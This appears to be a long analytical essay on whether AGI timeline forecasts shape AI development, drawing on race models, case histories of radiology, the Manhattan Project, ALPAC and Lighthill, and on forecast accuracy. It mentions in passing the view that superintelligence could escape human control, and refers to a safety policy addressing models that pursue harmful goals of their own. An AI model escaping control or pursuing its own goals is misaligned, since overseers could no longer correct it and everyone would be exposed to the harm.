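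KQED reports that Holsapple, a researcher at the Clearinghouse, attributes the decline in computing partly to fewer international students and partly to AI. Some of the decline also began too early for recent forecasts to explain it. Stanford awarded almost 14% fewer bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2026 than in 2025 (Bensen, 2026, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*). Most of those graduates would have chosen their subject by 2024, a year before *AI 2027* was published.

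The loss of people who understand AI is also smaller than the fall in enrolment suggests. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes students of psychology and music taking AI courses. At Northwestern University, the number of new computer science majors has started to shrink, but so many other students want classes that the department is trying to hire three more professors.

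A fall in computer science enrolment could slow AI development, but only after a lag. A student who chose another subject in autumn 2026 would otherwise have graduated in about 2030 and completed a doctorate in about 2035. If AGI arrives in 2029, that choice will have made no difference to the date, but a shortage of researchers might cause a delay if AGI would otherwise have arrived in 2045. A forecast of early AGI that deters students therefore slows progress most if it was already too early, and any delay increases its error.

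### The radiologists who were supposed to disappear

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed it might take ten.

Bo Gong and colleagues surveyed 322 Canadian medical students for a 2019 paper. Only 29% expected AI to replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, but 68% thought it would reduce demand for them. One-sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said they would not consider it because of anxiety about AI. Sit and colleagues (2020) surveyed 484 British medical students, and 49% said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. Neither survey measured the effect of Hinton's remark, since students could have formed their views from many other reports about AI.

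The number of training places still grew. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. Mousa cites a study in which image analysis took up 36% of radiologists' time.

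There is little sign that the forecast changed how many people became radiologists, though it may have changed which people did. Medicare, the government health programme for older Americans, pays for much of the country's specialist training, and in 1997 Congress capped the number of places it funds. When a specialty has more applicants than places, another applicant can take the place of a student who is put off. Hospitals might have added even more places without the warnings about AI. Enrolment in computer science is more vulnerable to a discouraging forecast, because many universities adjust the size of the course to demand.

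If hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016, as Hinton advised, a shortage would have begun in the early 2020s, when that year's trainees would have qualified. Patients would have waited longer for scan results. Hospitals might have bought more diagnostic software to cope, but the shortage would hardly have changed the date of AGI, because radiologists do not build frontier AI models.

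## Do short timelines make governments and rivals race or slow down?

Governments can move the date of AGI more directly than students or employers can, because they can fund a national programme or ban development. A short timeline gives them a reason to do either. An official who expects AGI in three years might conclude that the country has to build it first, or that nobody should build it yet.

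*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts by what they expect AI to do. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" think that whoever first builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, will be able to overpower everyone else. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" think superintelligence will escape human control and may kill us all. Both groups expect fast progress and disagree mainly about whether anyone could control the result, so a forecast date alone is not enough to decide whether to speed up or stop.

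### A race that trades safety for speed

The best-known model of such a race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that harms every team.

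A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team could win with any level below 0.5, and would rather take that risk than lose. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3, where the second team could catch up only by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70%. A leader with an advantage of 1 or more could choose complete safety.

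The table applies the model's formulas to five cases and gives the chance of disaster under three assumptions about what the teams know.

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

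In every row, risk is lowest when teams lack information, because a team that cannot tell whether it is in a close race has less reason to cut corners. Risk rises with more competitors or more enmity, and falls with a higher μ because skill then matters more than skimping on safety.

The model applies to published timelines even though it contains no dates. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI teams in 2013 were almost completely ignorant, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. A credible short timeline reduces that ignorance, especially if it draws on evidence about a particular company's progress, as the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast did. In the model, publishing such a timeline could lead every team to take fewer precautions.

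### When openness makes restraint easier

That result depends on the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so that the weaker of two states sometimes wins. States that learn each other's capabilities may relax if they are far apart, or drastically cut safety if they are close. In the model, making capabilities public is riskier than letting each state know only its own if small leads usually decide the race, and safer otherwise.

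The case for openness is stronger when firms can keep adjusting their speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. If either firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both are exposed to a common disaster. The firms always race when the risk of disaster, the pace of safety research and their ongoing profits are all low. They hold back when all three are high, and can do either in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, presumably because rivals cannot respond to advances they don't know about. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that firms push the technology further when their information about rivals is out of date.

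These models seem closer to the AI industry, where companies release new systems every few months and watch one another's releases. They suggest that a forecast based on evidence both sides can check might support an agreement to slow down. An unsupported claim that a rival will have AGI in two years is more likely to cause alarm, because the listener cannot check it.

### Can a warning speed up a rival?

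An AI laboratory that warns of a dangerous capability also reveals that it has built an advanced system. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof of such a danger so that others can protect themselves, for instance by patching software. The proof doesn't directly show the laboratory's overall progress, but advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so a rival may infer that it is falling behind and bring forward its next training run.

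In the model, the rival sometimes accelerates after a warning if a dangerous finding is a strong enough sign of a competitive threat, even though the warning also shows that rushing is riskier. Laboratories with valuable leads therefore keep quiet more often. Over part of the model's range, doubling what a laboratory gains from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival accelerate, so the rival accelerates four times as often. Ding shows that voluntary warnings still reduce the overall risk if a laboratory's only reward for giving them is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too.

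Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation of the model "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that it is impossible to tell from public records whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. A case from mathematics gives clearer evidence that laboratories react to each other. OpenAI has reported that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This shows how quickly a leading laboratory can react to news about a competitor, although a rumour that someone has nearly solved a problem is more specific than an AGI timeline.

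Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied rivalry in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* by having 338 people play a racing game in pairs. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, but unsafe moves raised the risk of a setback for a player who won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people facing a 90% maximum would play more safely than those facing 60%, but found no difference.

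An exploratory analysis found that players were more likely to choose an unsafe move if their opponent had just done so, with odds 80–90% higher in the two fullest versions of the analysis. The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, since being behind was associated with riskier play but the association was statistically significant in only one of those versions, and only narrowly. No player received a forecast, so the experiment supports the idea that people copy a rival's recklessness more than the idea that timelines cause it.

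### Is the US–China race to AGI real?

Governments might start racing because they have heard that a race is under way. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated talk of a race as a danger separate from those of an actual race. If each country believes the other is racing, both have reason to start, much as Merton's depositors had reason to withdraw their money. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the talk had some basis, since companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI.

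Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, calling the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon, and that its leaders had not made AGI a national priority. The government was mainly trying to get businesses to use AI. In their view, the real race was between American companies, which cited the threat of Chinese AGI when lobbying against regulation.

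Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, adds that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI and that the state has not pooled the country's computing power in one project. According to the article, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

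Others think the talk of a race describes a real rivalry. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If Chinese companies can build AGI without a national programme, China's lack of one is not very reassuring to American officials.

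There is strong evidence of commercial competition but weak evidence that the Chinese state is racing to AGI. As late as October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China did not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first.

There is less evidence on whether American talk has changed what China does. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just after the White House had declared a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant said the declaration made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. That is only one anecdote. A large American state project might have a stronger effect than talk. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan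 Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence "threadbare". Had Congress followed the advice, China could have had its best reason yet to start its own programme.

### The race against a German atomic bomb

The original Manhattan Project also began with fear of a rival. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was interested. The first government grant for the work was only $6,000. The effort grew after a British committee, codenamed MAUD, estimated in July 1941 that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Roosevelt approved a larger programme that October. The United States spent about $2 billion, employed about 120,000 people at the peak and tested a bomb in July 1945, about a year and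 a half after the British date.

Germany spent around 8 million Reichsmarks, or $2 million, on its atomic bomb program, a thousandth of what the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. The German army had decided by early 1942 that a bomb would take too long to affect the war. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein's later remark that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

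The short American timeline and the long German one were thus both partly self-fulfilling. But Germany also had less industry to spare and had driven many of its best physicists abroad, so timelines don't explain the whole difference. The discovery of fission, which scientists everywhere had read about in 1939, would probably have led to some kind of bomb programme anyway. But it is hard to imagine the United States spending $2 billion on one in wartime without the fear of a German bomb.

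The American programme continued even after American investigators found papers in Strasbourg in late 1944 showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Secrecy did not prevent the next race, with the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and urged Stalin to start a bomb project. Their silence helped to speed up a rival, which a laboratory's silence never does in Ding's model.

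### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In the 1980s, governments raced to compete with an AI project that did not succeed. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the ten-year project in 1982 to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason and converse with people. *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, warned Americans that Japan might take over the computer industry. The American and British governments both started large programmes in response.

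| Programme | Began | Approximate cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982 | ¥57 billion ($300–400 million) | Parallel computers and logic software that few businesses used |
| Strategic Computing Initiative (US) | 1983 | $1 billion over ten years | Progress in parallel computing, but no machine intelligence |
| Alvey Programme (UK) | 1983 | £350 million, partly from industry | Closer links between universities and firms, but no revival of the computer industry |

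The two responses cost several times as much as the Japanese project. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that ran the American programme, probably wanted to expand its work on computing anyway, so the Japanese project may have helped it get the money without prompting the request. The British response is easier to attribute to Japan, because the government set up the committee that proposed the Alvey Programme after a British delegation heard the Japanese plans in Tokyo.

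In both historical cases, a forecast about a rival led governments to spend a great deal. The bomb arrived soon afterwards because physicists already understood roughly how to make one and needed factories. AI researchers in the 1980s did not know how to build a machine that could reason like a person, and an extra billion dollars did not change that. A race is more likely to bring AGI forward, as it did the bomb, if today's methods are enough to build it. If AGI needs ideas that nobody has had, much of the money may fail to produce it, as happened with the Fifth Generation project.

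### Warnings meant to prevent what they predict

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project called for a slowdown, hoping to make its own forecast self-defeating. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, also called for a pause that month.

Earlier appeals attracted a lot of support but did not stop development. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that more than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. No leading laboratory did so. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

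By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. According to the magazine *Reason*, Casar said in November that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. Even a failed bill could affect AI development if it made investors less willing to pay for data centres that a later law might leave idle. It could also encourage a laboratory to finish its work before a ban took effect.

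Anthropic already has a rule that a forecast can trigger. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and the threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it. In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current models.

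The 2025 version of the policy set this threshold at two years of progress in one year, based on the average pace from 2018 to 2024. Crossing it required Anthropic to protect its models against theft by state-backed hackers and to explain how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026 to rely more on published risk reports and less on fixed requirements. Rules like these slow a company down only if the precautions take time or use staff who would otherwise be improving its models.

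A rule triggered by expectations is useful because a company that waits for proof of dangerous acceleration may have too little time to prepare. Its weakness is that the company subject to the rule also makes the forecast. A government could rely on outside forecasters instead, but they would usually know less about the company's research.

### Is it in a country's interest to stop?

Many supporters of racing accept that AI is dangerous. They argue that once AI can do AI research, even a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up, and the leader could then disarm its rivals. In their view, a country that stops alone would let a rival decide its future. Some hope that a coalition of democracies would use such a lead to offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for not building dangerous AI.

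Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this reasoning defeats itself. They grant two of its assumptions: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed, rational and mainly concerned with survival. But if China believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear deterrent useless, it would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower could also destroy the country that built it, if that country lost control. And if the builders kept control, they would have enough power to end democracy at home.

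Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each side in a prisoner's dilemma does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers that both hold back and races only because it expects the other to race, so the remedy is to verify that both are holding back.

They thought this was feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That now looks doubtful, because Amadori and colleagues list Meta and Alibaba among the companies aiming for superintelligence, and both also use AI in ordinary commercial products. The argument also applies only to people who expect a sudden and decisive advantage, so it would do little to persuade someone who wants to lead in AI for gradual economic or military gains.

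Roussel and colleagues instead ask how bad a loss of control would have to be for pausing to be in a state's interest. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. In a simplified version of their model, two states are equally capable and luck plays no part. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely 0 and a catastrophe −C. If both states pause, each has an even chance of eventually building superintelligence first, so each can expect 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses is certain to build it first, and can expect 0.85 − 0.15C.

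Racing against a state that has paused is therefore worthwhile if C is below about 2.3. Above that, each state prefers to pause if the other does. But pausing while the other races gives up the prize without reducing the danger, so even a frightened government needs some assurance that its rival will pause too. In the full model, a state that is well ahead or considers catastrophe extremely bad may pause whatever its rival does.

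The 15% figure is the weakest part of the argument. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Those answers do not show how much danger comes from racing, or how much a pause would remove. (Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute.)

The model helps explain why one forecast can have opposite effects. In it, states are more inclined to race when they are more certain that superintelligence is possible, and more inclined to pause when they believe losing control would do more harm. *AI 2027* may have encouraged both, since it described superintelligence as achievable within a few years and possibly fatal.

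### What officials did

American policy has so far leaned towards racing, though its link with timelines is loose. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT's release, officials in the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was near and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. They focused on keeping advanced chips from China. But the administration had introduced its first broad chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so the new beliefs can at most have strengthened an existing policy.

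Under President Trump, some officials stopped believing in short timelines but kept talking about a race. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, described winning as having the world run on American technology, which was a reason to sell more chips abroad. Belief in a short timeline may therefore affect what governments compete over more than whether they compete.

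JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read *AI 2027*. In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, the vice-president said he had read the paper by one of Douthat's earlier guests, Kokotajlo. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because if China didn't pause too, Americans could end up enslaved to "PRC-mediated AI".

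At a summit in Paris that February, two months before *AI 2027* came out, Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. His worry about China was also already common in Washington. Neither view should be credited to the scenario, and there is no sign that it changed his policy.

Voters may be more open to a pause. Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and they say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports this result. Such polls do not show whether people would be more supportive if they expected superintelligence sooner. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen respondents different arrival dates, as Brüll and colleagues gave tax advisers different information about automation, and then asking about specific laws. They would also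 need to ask about China, since a voter who fears superintelligence in 2028 may want a pause only if both countries agree to one.

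## What do cautious timelines signal, and do forecasters shade their dates?

Telling voters or officials that AGI is decades away can affect policy too. Some will take this as scientific caution, while others will conclude that they needn't hurry or that it is too early to regulate. A forecaster who only meant to be careful may therefore encourage delay.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would transform society over decades, much as electricity did. Even if AI's abilities improve quickly, businesses and hospitals take years to reorganise around them. They offered this as both a prediction and a prescription for how to treat AI. They wanted governments to gather better evidence, encourage the reporting of accidents and strengthen general defences such as cybersecurity. They opposed restricting powerful AI to a few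 developers because they thought this would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

Most of these policies would also be useful if AGI were close, except the advice against restrictions, because a government that waits for evidence of danger may not have time to pass a law. Following that advice could make AGI arrive sooner, since more developers would be free to work on it. But a government that expects slow change has less reason to fund a crash programme, so the net effect on the date is unclear.

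People can also act as if advanced AI is far off without relying on a published forecast. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) recalls that policymakers who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw a mundane technology, and it was hard to interest them in anything but laissez-faire. Anthropic and other safety advocates therefore concentrated on modest measures, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. Amodei is describing his own lobbying, so his account may be biased, but it is plausible that judging AI by its present abilities has the same effect as believing a long forecast.

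A forecaster with a late median can still take early risks seriously. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Yet Erdil also sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and he agrees with Kokotajlo that society needs a plan. A headline that gave only the 2040 median would omit the chance of much earlier change, which matters most to a government.

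### The ALPAC report on machine translation

The effects of official pessimism are easiest to study in two cases where public agencies asked for an assessment of a field and then cut its funding. The earlier case began with a short timeline. In 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating some 60 Russian sentences. One of their leaders, Léon Dostert, suggested that machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years.

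American agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation by the mid-1960s, when they asked the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess the results. The committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and twice as expensive, and that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of it becoming useful. It recommended funding basic research in linguistics and tools to help human translators instead. The agencies dropped most of their translation projects, and little work continued in the United States for about a decade.

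Canada kept funding machine translation. A Montreal group built Météo, which began translating weather bulletins from English into French in 1977, but its next project, on aircraft manuals, ended in 1981 because it cost too much. The European Community spent heavily on Eurotra in the 1980s and never got a working product. General-purpose translation improved greatly only after IBM researchers began training programs on large collections of translated text around 1990. That approach needed far more computing power and digitised text than anyone had in 1966.

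ALPAC was therefore probably right about the methods of its day, and the countries that ignored it gained only a little. Some funders had also lost patience before the report appeared. The CIA, for example, stopped funding the Georgetown project in 1963.

There is an indirect argument that pessimism delayed progress. ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, attacked speech recognition research in 1969, and Bell Labs stopped funding it for several years. IBM's translation team came out of speech recognition, so researchers might have found the statistical approach to translation sooner if that field had been more active. Warren Weaver, who helped start machine translation, had suggested a similar approach in 1949.

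### The Lighthill report on AI

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician who did not work on AI, for a similar verdict. He reported in 1973 that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. Programs that solved toy problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. He approved of industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but saw little value in research on general-purpose robots.

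The council reduced its support, especially for robotics, though the size of the cut is uncertain. For the next decade only a few universities, such as Edinburgh, did much AI research. Funding recovered in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, which the government started because of Japan's plans, not because anyone had refuted Lighthill.

The United States kept funding AI, although DARPA also made cuts in the mid-1970s without being prompted by a report like Lighthill's. American researchers built expert systems, which apply hundreds of handwritten rules to tasks such as diagnosing infections. These became a business in the early 1980s, so British companies may have missed some sales. But the market collapsed later that decade, and general-purpose robots were no closer in America than in Britain. Meanwhile, Edinburgh's researchers helped make the programming language Prolog practical, and Japan's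 Fifth Generation project drew on it.

The historian Jon Agar argued in 2020 that the council had steered Lighthill's supposedly independent report from the start. If so, officials' doubts may have caused both the report and the cuts, and the report mainly gave officials a respectable reason for cutting. In both countries, disappointing results came before the pessimism. The two reports probably changed who did the research and where, but it is much less likely that either delayed human-level AI by anything close to the length of the cuts.

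In both cases a few public agencies funded almost all the research, so one sceptical committee could end nearly all work in a field. Today's AI companies rely on private capital, so no committee could do that to them, but a change in investors' timelines might.

### Who gains from an early or a late date?

A forecaster shades a date by publishing an earlier or later date than the one they expect. Company heads have a reason to choose an early date, because investors and recruits want to join before any company succeeds. Safety advocates get more attention for a danger three years away than for one thirty years away. Late dates help opponents of regulation, who can call any new law premature, and sceptical commentators, whose audience expects them to doubt the industry.

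Each of these motives has a cost attached. A short date can invite regulation that a company does not want, and people whose dates pass uneventfully lose credibility. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices on AI risk demanded extreme action without good evidence, which made a backlash inevitable. (He runs a company that such action would have restrained.)

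Speakers may also vary the message with the audience. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that Altman has said AGI could arrive with the world going on "in mostly the same way", while assuring investors that returns will follow once the technology exists. Anthropic's wording varied too. According to Redwood Research, a March 2025 company blog post said Anthropic expected "powerful AI", its term for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. The post described a formal submission to the White House, which said only that such systems could emerge that soon. Amodei's original essay had added that they might take much longer.

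### What does spending reveal about a speaker's beliefs?

A forecaster gives up almost nothing by naming a date, so economists would call it cheap talk. Spending money as if the date were right is more convincing, but it reveals less than one might think.

Suppose a data centre returns three times its cost if AGI arrives within three years, and half its cost otherwise. If p is the probability of early arrival, building breaks even when 3p + 0.5(1 − p) = 1, which gives p = 20%. An executive who says the chance is 60% and then builds has shown only that they believe it is at least 20%. If the company could recover 90% of the cost without early AGI, by using the data centre for other business, the threshold would fall to about 5%. If it would recover nothing, the threshold would be 33%.

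Anyone comparing a speaker's date with their budget should therefore look for commitments that the speaker cannot reverse and that pay off only if the date is right. Low spending is also hard to interpret, since it can reflect a fear of bankruptcy, as it did at Anthropic.

Calls for restraint are also easy to make. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts Amodei's calls to slow down with his company's doubled pace. The contrast makes his words weak evidence unless he backs them with some sacrifice, but it does not prove that he is insincere. A company can want everyone to slow down and still expect to lose by slowing down alone.

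Letting in outside evaluators is one such step. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could accelerate other developers. A company interested only in hype would have had reason to publish that evidence, but the redactions also stop investors and legislators from checking METR's conclusion.

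### Do AGI dates follow funding needs?

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that shifting AGI dates often reflect funding cycles and competitive pressure. Some of Altman's statements are consistent with this. He wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away and said in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. OpenAI raised up to $40 billion that April. But AI companies raise money so often that almost any statement would come shortly before a funding round. Belsunces Gonçalves relies on such statements and does not measure whether dates moved with the need for money.

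One of the paper's own examples is evidence against this. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He gave the same date in 2023, after Google had bought the company and ChatGPT had set off an investment boom. A proper test would need hundreds of dated forecasts to check whether company heads' dates move earlier before funding rounds, compared with the dates of people who have seen the same models but have nothing to sell.

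### Whose forecasts came true?

If company heads had shortened their timelines mainly to raise money, progress should have fallen far behind their forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. In the table, FrontierMath tests difficult mathematics and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

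| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
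| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and Todd often did too, though his forecasts were bolder than most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

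It is unclear how that rule applies to AGI. If leaders are up to a year late regardless of what they predict, a forecast of two years means two to three years. If AGI takes up to three times as long as they predict, the same forecast means two to six years.

Todd's method has several weaknesses. He took numbers from a forecasting panel he had joined, a survey of AI researchers and his own article of March 2025, but he did not score every group on the same questions, and his verdict on company leaders is a general judgement. He also chose which forecasts to discuss, and a period of surprisingly fast progress makes anyone who habitually predicts early dates look accurate. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. Todd also had a stake in the conclusion, because he co-founded 80,000 Hours and had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

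Company leaders look much worse under a stricter rule. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks a forecast as missed if it has not come true by its deadline. By August 2026 it had settled five well-known forecasts and found only one correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included predictions by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk.

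Whether Amodei's forecast counts as a miss depends on the rule used to judge it. He said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic later reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's own code contributions in September 2026, eighteen months after he spoke. He clearly missed his deadline, but the result was just within Todd's rule of thumb, at least for one company that was unusually keen on AI coding.

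Other evidence supports Todd on superforecasters more than on experts. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the same pattern in an earlier tournament, where respondents, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI's scores on several tests. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close. The forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low.

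People worried about AI safety have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on numerical measures had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later revised this to about 75%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described expecting too little progress. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast was that AI would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time by the end of the year. By early March METR's estimate for the best model was already about 12 hours, though with a very wide margin of error. If safety advocates were consistently shading their dates to get attention, we would not expect a mistake like Cotra's.

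### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's prediction is the most useful test, because Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked out in November 2025 what would have to happen along the way. He defined powerful AI as systems that could fully automate AI research and most other remote work. He put the chance of this by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because it would require progress far faster than existing trends.

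Greenblatt worked backwards from March 2027 and estimated that AI would need to make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September. It would then have to automate their work entirely by December, and all AI research by February. He himself expected a speed-up of only about 1.75 times by the end of 2026.

Progress was faster than he expected. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), he raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that this would require AI to make researchers about ten times as productive, and noted that Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about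 twelve.

Greenblatt's own rule of thumb leads to a similar conclusion. He had written that making engineers ten times faster might speed up overall AI progress by only 70%, which is also Lifland and colleagues' estimate of AI's current contribution at Anthropic. These figures are uncertain and do not all measure the same thing, but they put Anthropic ahead of the September milestone.

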